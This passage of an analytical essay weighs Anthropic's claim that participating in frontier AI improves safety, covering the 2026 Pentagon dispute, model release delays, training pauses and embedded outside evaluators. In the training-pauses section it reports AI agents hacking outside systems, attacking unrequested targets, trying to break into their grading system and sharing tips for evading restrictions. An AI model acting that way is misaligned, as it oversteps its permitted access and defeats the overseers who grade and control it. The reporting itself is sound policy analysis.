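Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit. He believes that its founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He praises the company for setting precedents on transparency, publishing valuable safety research, working with politicians on regulation and raising awareness of the risks. He also says it has recently made real sacrifices voluntarily, including delaying its next major training run. He thinks it is now extraordinarily well placed to do good if it questions some of the beliefs that got it there. But he argues that demonstrating good standards may have little effect on rivals without trust and cooperation,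 according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

### Does a developer have to lead?

Amodei concedes that leading speeds up the field, but defends it by arguing that it gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals. In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. He adds in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent when a company is behind.

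The best-documented example of Anthropic's influence supports the footnote more than the reply. When Anthropic published its safety framework in 2023, its best model was well behind GPT-4, so any influence its example had on OpenAI's decision to follow didn't depend on having the best model. Amodei could answer that the company's influence over customers, recruits and governments has grown since then. CA23 agrees that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy, and thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But being a successful company near the frontier may bring most of that influence, and Amodei has not shown how much being first adds.

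Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's comment, after the White House's AI accord of September 2026, that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, this would justify almost any amount of acceleration. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better, but argued that the company's costly decisions in favour of safety, such as delaying its Mythos model, far outweigh Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions came at a substantial cost, but he thinks a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

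A lead could also give a developer time to work on safety. According to CA23, Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use up its lead on safety research. CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month at that point. Anthropic's record in November 2026 went unmatched for about a week, which gives some support to this prediction. Anthropic's unreleased models may give it a longer lead, but its rivals may also have stronger models they have not released.

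### A duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares's criticism applies however small the acceleration turns out to be. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he calls the participation claim an excuse, but says he is unsure whether it is moral to build the technology when others are racing to build it too. He is confident that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on a greater responsibility to do everything in their power to change those circumstances.

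Soares argues that Amodei falls short of this in public. Soares says that when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation. The closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". If public alarm is one of the few things that could slow every company at once, a leader who plays down the danger weakens it.

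Anthropic accepted a conditional form of this duty in *Core Views*. It said that if making AI safe proved extremely hard, its role would be to provide the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. Soares thinks the duty already applies, because company leaders acknowledge a sizable chance of disaster. Amodei can point to his proposals for laws that would slow every developer, including his own company. Hardly anyone could satisfy a demand to do everything in their power, but a developer that says the race forces it to build dangerous technology should at least be willing to give up some of its lead to make the race less necessary.

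### How much acceleration the evidence supports

Anthropic's direct effect, measured by released models, ranges from zero (September 2024 to April 2025) to about four months (November 2026, on the more generous calculation). These leads do not add up from year to year. If Anthropic is four months ahead in both 2026 and 2027, removing its models leaves the field four months behind in 2027, not eight.

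The leads could add up if each one made rivals hurry or taught them something they built on. The total speedup could then be a year or more, though nobody has produced evidence for that. It could also be close to zero, or negative, if Anthropic's founders would otherwise have sped up OpenAI. A few months is the most reasonable estimate. That is much less than the harshest critics suggest, but Amodei cannot treat it as negligible while arguing that the field needs to slow down.

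## The 2026 Pentagon dispute and the claim to displace worse actors

Even if Anthropic has brought dangerous capabilities forward by a few months, displacing less careful companies could make up for it. Anthropic's dispute in early 2026 with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was an unusually public test of this part of the participation claim.

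### How the dispute unfolded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them. By January 2026 its terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

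In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought current models were not dependable enough to power them, though he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence.

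On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI signed an agreement the same day to put its models on the military's classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman announced it hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand.

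Under the law Hegseth cited, a supply chain risk is the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic might alter Claude during military operations, and that it wanted a role in approving them. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time for any exception to the prohibitions. But Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the military has deployed it. She also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, in which he wrote "we are very close here" about a new contract.

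Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. This is a better argument for the Pentagon than one that depends on suspecting sabotage.

The courts have split, partly because Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and overturned the designation before her. Michael responded that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude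 posed a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

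### What the replacements agreed to

OpenAI published the main clauses of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Next Web and Tom's Hardware quote parts of the agreement Google reached in April.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms, with the March additions | Google's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most national security work | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
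| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | The model may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance prohibited | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" | The same "should not" wording, for mass surveillance |
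| Enforcement | By contract only | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own filters and has cleared staff involved | Google must help adjust safety settings on request and cannot veto lawful decisions |

OpenAI's prohibition on autonomous weapons applies only where another rule already requires human control, so it depends on government policy in a way that Anthropic's did not. OpenAI says that its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. However, the only dated Pentagon policy in the published text is a directive cited for its testing requirements, and the sentence about human control has no date. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. This restriction is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its connection, but less of one for a weapon that receives its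 targets over a network.

The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After a backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon quickly agreed on stronger language. OpenAI published it on 2 March, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had formally signed it. The added language covers commercially purchased data, which was Amodei's main example.

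The new language still covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, whereas Anthropic had also worried that Claude might gather more data about Americans than its user intended. The law also already lets agencies buy such data, so it is unclear what a ban "consistent with applicable laws" would stop. But OpenAI's terms look stricter than Anthropic's on one point, because the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

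OpenAI claims that its safeguards are better overall because it can check how the military uses its models, while other developers relied mainly on usage policies. Lin's findings partly support this. Anthropic could not enforce its two prohibitions technically and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

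Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's checks work. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the contract amendment that The Intercept obtained. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document, which called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's checks "safety theater". He apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and said it did not reflect his considered views.

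On paper, OpenAI accepted looser terms than Anthropic on weapons and roughly similar terms on surveillance, with a better means of enforcement if it works as described. Google's terms look weakest. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called them "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). xAI's terms are not public. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the limits in any of its new contracts.

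### Displacement in both directions

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies to use their products on classified networks. As George's colleague in Williams's example would have predicted, the work goes on whoever refuses it.

But some of these companies would probably have joined Claude on the classified networks even if Anthropic had accepted every demand. Google, OpenAI and xAI, like Anthropic, had held contracts to build military prototypes since July 2025. OpenAI had agreed to expand its contract on 6 February, three weeks before Anthropic's deadline. The Pentagon's AI chief said that avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority.

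Anthropic refused two uses of Claude but did not withdraw. It offered to keep supplying the model at nominal cost until the military had moved to another provider. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in bombing Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. In April there were reports that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The dispute therefore shows that a refusal did not stop the military from using AI, but it can't show what the military would have done without Claude.

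The evidence that Anthropic's participation kept out something worse is strongest for the period before the dispute. Amodei says Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and its two prohibitions applied there for about two years, but only because the Pentagon tolerated them. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. After that, Anthropic could stay only by giving up the terms that distinguished it from a less careful supplier.

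If Anthropic had signed, it would have displaced a rival without improving the contract. It might still have supplied a more reliable model or more careful engineers, but that is all it could have given up by refusing. Critics who say Anthropic let in a supplier with looser terms should compare those terms with the ones Anthropic could have obtained. Michael's email suggests that a compromise may have been close, so Anthropic might have given up more than Hegseth's public demands imply.

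### Effects on rivals, staff and customers

OpenAI's March additions are the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal influenced a rival. They came within days and addressed the use of purchased data, an issue Amodei had raised. The immediate cause was public criticism of OpenAI's deal, but the refusal had given critics something to compare it with. OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. This looks like a small race to the top, driven by embarrassment rather than hiring.

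Employee pressure achieved less. OpenAI and Google staff filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter urging their chief executive to refuse a classified deal, but Google confirmed the deal the next day.

After the refusal, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with concerns about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, but Lin attributed the rise to her earlier order blocking the measures.

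These losses make the refusal a fairly good costly signal. Anthropic knew about the threatened penalty before it refused, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed. Amodei includes the clash in his list of costly decisions in favour of safety although, as Mowshowitz notes, he concedes that people could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. The refusal shows that Anthropic cares about two particular uses of AI, but it is much weaker evidence that the company would give up its position at the frontier to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

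The penalty may also have discouraged other companies from refusing. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The new agreements the Pentagon announced in May were for "lawful operational use", according to DW. But before he imposed any penalty, Hegseth had told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the concerns Anthropic raised. If so, they may not have needed deterring. Google did leave a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review and still got its classified deal, so quietly declining one project seems to have been much safer than publicly refusing a general condition.

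Congress had not settled the matter either. Legislation on military AI was stalled in late April, and outside groups hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence bill.

### Keeping democracies ahead

Amodei opened his February statement by stressing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. This is a displacement claim about countries, in which democratic developers must lead so that authoritarian states do not. If the claim is right, removing a democratic developer should leave authoritarian states closer to the lead or ahead, and democratic governments will put a lead to better use than authoritarian ones would.

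The measured lead over China is short. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in cybersecurity, and that gap is the more relevant one if cyberattacks are the main concern.

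Neither figure directly compares countries. Raschka put the best American open-weight model about six months behind, further back than the Chinese one, so his figure partly reflects the difference between open and closed models. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models on either side and the number of chips each country has for running models.

Even a perfect measure of the gap would not reveal what caused it. Suppose that without a certain American company, the United States would reach some dangerous capability in month 12 and China in month 15. Here are three effects the company might have:

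| | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the company | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| It speeds up both countries equally | Month 8 | Month 11 | 3 months |
| It speeds up the United States more | Month 8 | Month 13 | 5 months |
| It speeds up China more | Month 11 | Month 13 | 2 months |

Observers see only the actual dates. They would see a three-month gap even if the company had not lengthened the lead and had only brought the danger forward by four months. The case in the last row is possible because rivals can learn from a leader's published research or train their own models on its models' outputs (distillation).

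Other causes could explain the gap, including American limits on chip exports to China and the larger sums that American companies can invest. Anthropic has lobbied for the export limits and may deserve some credit for that if they account for much of the gap, but this wouldn't show that it had to build frontier models. Amodei also says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is a real sacrifice, but its effect depends on how much those firms lose by using a Chinese model instead.

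The lead also belongs to several companies. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's in mid-November, so China would have been barely closer to the front without Anthropic's models. The lead could depend on American developers as a group without depending on any one of them. Each can truthfully say that democracies would fall behind if they all stopped, but that doesn't establish what would happen if only one did.

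The Pentagon dispute is some evidence against the prediction that democracies will use a lead in AI well. An elected government demanded the freedom to use AI in ways that Amodei considers incompatible with democratic values, then punished the company that refused. But Anthropic was able to criticise the government in public, take it to court and win a ruling against it, and employees of its competitors filed a brief supporting it. A company in an authoritarian state would probably not have those options, which supports Amodei's preference for democracies. However, the options depend on courts and public pressure continuing to restrain the government, and a lead in AI does nothing to guarantee that they will.

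## Delayed releases, training pauses and outside evaluators in 2026

The Pentagon dispute was about what a customer may do with a model. In the same year, developers also slowed their own work or opened it to outside scrutiny. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for four months, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, and both agreed to let in outside assessors. These decisions test the race-to-the-top claim better than safety frameworks do, because a company gives up more by taking them than by publishing a policy. The important questions are who acted first, what they gave up, and whether rivals then did the same or only said they would.

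### The Mythos delay

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few organisations that defend against cyberattacks (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). A head start like this lets defenders find and repair software flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

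The arithmetic is plausible, since four months is most of a six-month lead and could be all of a shorter one. But Anthropic gave up four months of general sales and of being visibly ahead, which is a lead in the market rather than in research. A company's own researchers can still use a model that it withholds from customers, and that use is increasingly valuable. One of Nathan Calvin's complaints was that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. So the delay probably protected outsiders from attacks without much slowing Anthropic's progress towards the next model.

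The delay could have had ulterior motives. A new model may be expensive to run, so a company short of chips has reason to ration it. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising. And a company whose product helped criminals break into hospitals would face lawsuits and new laws, so even one that cared only about profit might wait. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of Amodei's decisions were schemes, but he believes other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several cases, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

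The timing of the release helps distinguish these motives. A company short of chips would have released the models after new capacity arrived, while a cautious one would have released them once the safeguards worked. Amodei's account fits the second pattern, but he is describing his own company's motives. Anthropic could strengthen the account by publishing when the safeguards passed their tests and how much spare computing power it had at the time.

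In October Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits (ways of using a software flaw to break in). This was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos and four months after it went on general sale. The finding makes the delay look more useful in one way, because the capability was going to spread and defenders needed whatever time they could get. It also shows the limits of one company's restraint, since safeguards on Mythos do not stop anyone from using GLM-5.3. Anthropic has an interest in the finding because it lobbies for limits on chip exports to China, although admitting that a rival has nearly caught up may not help its sales.

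No rival clearly copied Anthropic's delay. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August, but by then its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so it would have had good reason to slow down even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in February.

### The training pauses

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading their work. Researchers later found that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that agents in that episode made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions.

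OpenAI paused some of its training after the breaches and said so publicly. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems, though less seriously. Anthropic, which calls itself safety-focused, disclosed a pause of several weeks only after OpenAI had disclosed its own.

The order of the announcements does not show which company paused first. Outsiders may not notice when a company leaves a training run idle for weeks, and an idle run looks much the same whether the cause is caution, a chip shortage or a bug. Still, the race to the top depends on companies setting examples, which a pause nobody knows about cannot do. If one company's announcement made the other's easier, the influence ran from OpenAI to Anthropic. The same is true of OpenAI's later decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which Zarkesh praised.

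Amodei's theory doesn't require Anthropic to go first every time, but the participation claim holds only if Anthropic adds something. This episode offers little evidence that it did, because OpenAI paused in response to an accident. An argument that Anthropic made it easier for OpenAI to stop, by making caution more respectable over the years, would apply equally to every careful decision anyone makes.

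The pauses do say something about cost. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, Karnofsky predicted that pausing alone would cost it money and recruits. Some months later both companies paused, and in November they had the two best models on Epoch AI's index. Suppose a pause lasted six weeks and stopped all progress, which is surely an overestimate. At the average pace of 14 points a year, the loss would be:

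14 × 6/52 = 1.6 points

That is about a third of the lead that Claude Fable 5.2 held for a week in November. A developer can withstand a pause of this length, at least when a rival is pausing too and everyone can see why. This is little evidence that it could withstand the pause of several years that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's next level of security might require.

### Anthropic lets METR in

Because outsiders cannot see a pause, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his September essay. These are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. On 12 September he committed Anthropic to the idea unilaterally and asked governments to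 make its rivals match it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good technical case for embedding outside evaluators with AI developers. It points out that outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

Altman promised the same access that day. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported embedding outsiders within days. On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and others signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set out five things that would make such a programme credible:

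1. Evaluators are independent, control what they publish, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and any redactions are limited in time and purpose.
4. Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

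Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR had begun its first assessment inside the company on 12 August, a month before the pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

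On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

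These findings bear directly on acceleration, and outsiders could not have learned them from release dates. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed the part of Anthropic's August report on AI doing AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company with a veto over the review might well have removed that second judgment.

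However, METR had published harsh reviews before it had embedded staff. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic Risk Report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. Embedding gave METR more to examine, but both sides were already willing to publish criticism.

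### What the public could not see

Anthropic cannot change METR's conclusions, but it can remove non-public information that supports them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to reveal this, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

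Anthropic says the redactions remove information that could accelerate other developers. A company worried about the speed of AI development could reasonably withhold that information, but a company protecting its lead would want to withhold it too, so we can't tell from the redactions which motive is stronger.

A request from the British Parliament makes the two motives somewhat easier to tell apart. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, conceding that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Rivals would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked, so if Anthropic refuses that too, the worry about accelerating others will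 explain less of its behaviour.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic gives up by making the pledge. Inviting in critics is risky for any company, particularly one about to sell shares, and Anthropic had filed to go public by late October. Yet a finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before may please investors even if it alarms legislators. The pledge came with a call to slow the whole industry, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company making that call was winning the race. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. If he is right, the call for it cannot count as a costly signal, though it may still be good policy.

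The consulting firm Accenture, Anthropic's other main partner, raises a question about independence. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Whether it meets the Forum's first condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

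### How far OpenAI followed

OpenAI took 65 days to turn Altman's promise into agreements. On 16 November, it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms allow a fairly detailed comparison with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
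| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request it, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | METR may say what kinds of evidence are missing | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

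Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements differ most in the scope of access. METR could look at Anthropic's research as a whole, while each of OpenAI's assessors has an assigned topic. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent evaluation.

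Transluce, one of the assessors, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which is some of the bluntest evidence that OpenAI fell short of the pledge. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is particularly awkward, because a large part of the reason for having evaluators inside a company is to assess models it uses before releasing them.

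Other researchers made similar complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, which would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

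OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It is right about the standards, and Anthropic said the same thing in September. Some of OpenAI's terms are also good. Transluce accepts no payment, will report every request for access that OpenAI refuses, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee told Apollo. No one can compare the results yet, because METR has published its first assessment of Anthropic but Transluce's staff are only now starting work.

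OpenAI followed, but it adopted a narrower practice than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but reads the announcement as a retreat because it cites the company's commitments to the White House and leaves out Altman's pledge.

### Incidents, employees and the White House

A developer committed itself to a specific practice, and its closest rival promised the same practice within a day, in the same words. No safety framework spread that quickly. This looks at first like the clearest example of a race to the top on record, but three other pressures were pushing in the same direction.

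The summer's security incidents are the most important. The Hugging Face breach is one of two reasons Amodei gives for proposing to slow down, along with AI's growing role in building its successors, so Anthropic and OpenAI were responding to the same event. After such a breach, OpenAI needed an outsider to vouch for its systems. METR had already investigated the incident in August, and both METR and Apollo had worked with OpenAI before. Some deeper outside assessment was likely whatever Anthropic did.

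Giving evaluators access to internal models was not new either, since METR had run a pilot assessment of several companies early in the year. A reader commented beneath METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies could leave that pilot silently at any time, and that METR avoided some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. Anthropic's public commitment improved on this by making silent withdrawal much harder.

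Employees also pressed for change. Amodei introduces the goal of "pacing the frontier" with a link to an open letter of that name by employees of AI companies. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's essay, and Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who publicly supported him, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Pressure from staff is part of how the race to the top is supposed to work, since companies compete for the same researchers. But if employees at several companies were already making the same demand, each company had a reason to act regardless of Anthropic's example, and Anthropic itself may have been following its staff rather than leading the industry.

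On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection: controls on models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On 3 December the White House gave the six companies until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January.

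Altman made his pledge 17 days before the accord, so the accord cannot explain it. The December deadline cannot explain OpenAI's November agreements either, because the White House had not yet announced that deadline. But the accord could explain why the agreements were narrower than the pledge. The government's request for outside auditors or evaluators gave OpenAI an official standard that was easier to meet than the one Altman had set himself.

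Anthropic probably made Altman promise more, and sooner, than he otherwise would have. It also gave critics the phrase "employee-like access", which they used to judge what OpenAI delivered. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms similarly gave critics a point of comparison for OpenAI's deal. Anthropic's effect on what OpenAI's assessors can do is harder to identify. As a rough guess, the incidents made some outside assessment likely, the accord made it close to certain, and Anthropic's example influenced the details.

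The coming months offer a better test, because the leaders who endorsed embedded evaluators and the companies that signed the accord only partly overlap. Nadella endorsed embedded evaluators, but Microsoft is not among the accord's six signatories. Meta signed the accord, but the AI Evaluator Forum doesn't cite an endorsement from its chief executive. If Microsoft gives outsiders employee-like access and Meta merely hires an auditor, Anthropic's example will be the likelier explanation. If Meta goes as far as Microsoft, the government's request will look more important. Google and SpaceX have both reasons to act, so their programmes will provide little evidence of which one mattered.

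### Nine criticisms and nine costly decisions

In October Calvin, the chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that seemed at odds with its stated concern about safety. He was unhappy with how Anthropic had answered criticism of a leaked draft bill. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had helped safety at a commercial cost. Mowshowitz reproduces or summarises both lists, which the table sorts by subject.

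| | Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's costly decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A team designing its own chips; $500 billion of computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on speeding up AI research | Delaying Mythos |
| Safeguards and commitments | Dropping unilateral pause commitments; a second, weaker framework with nothing binding on internal use of models | Strict biological safeguards; extensive risk reports and model documentation |
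| Law and politics | Telling Congress that Claude's hacking incidents came from a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals; a draft bill overriding parts of state law; saying "you can't do safety from second place" | Backing California's SB 53 safety law; an essay proposing AI policy; supporting export controls; the clash with the Pentagon |
| Customers and money | | Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China; giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |

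Amodei called all four items on speed ordinary business. He defended the two on commitments as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the remaining three better. Anthropic had already walked back the letter to Congress. He also said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it, which outsiders could check. Customers who left for that reason would be good evidence that the safeguards lose Anthropic business.

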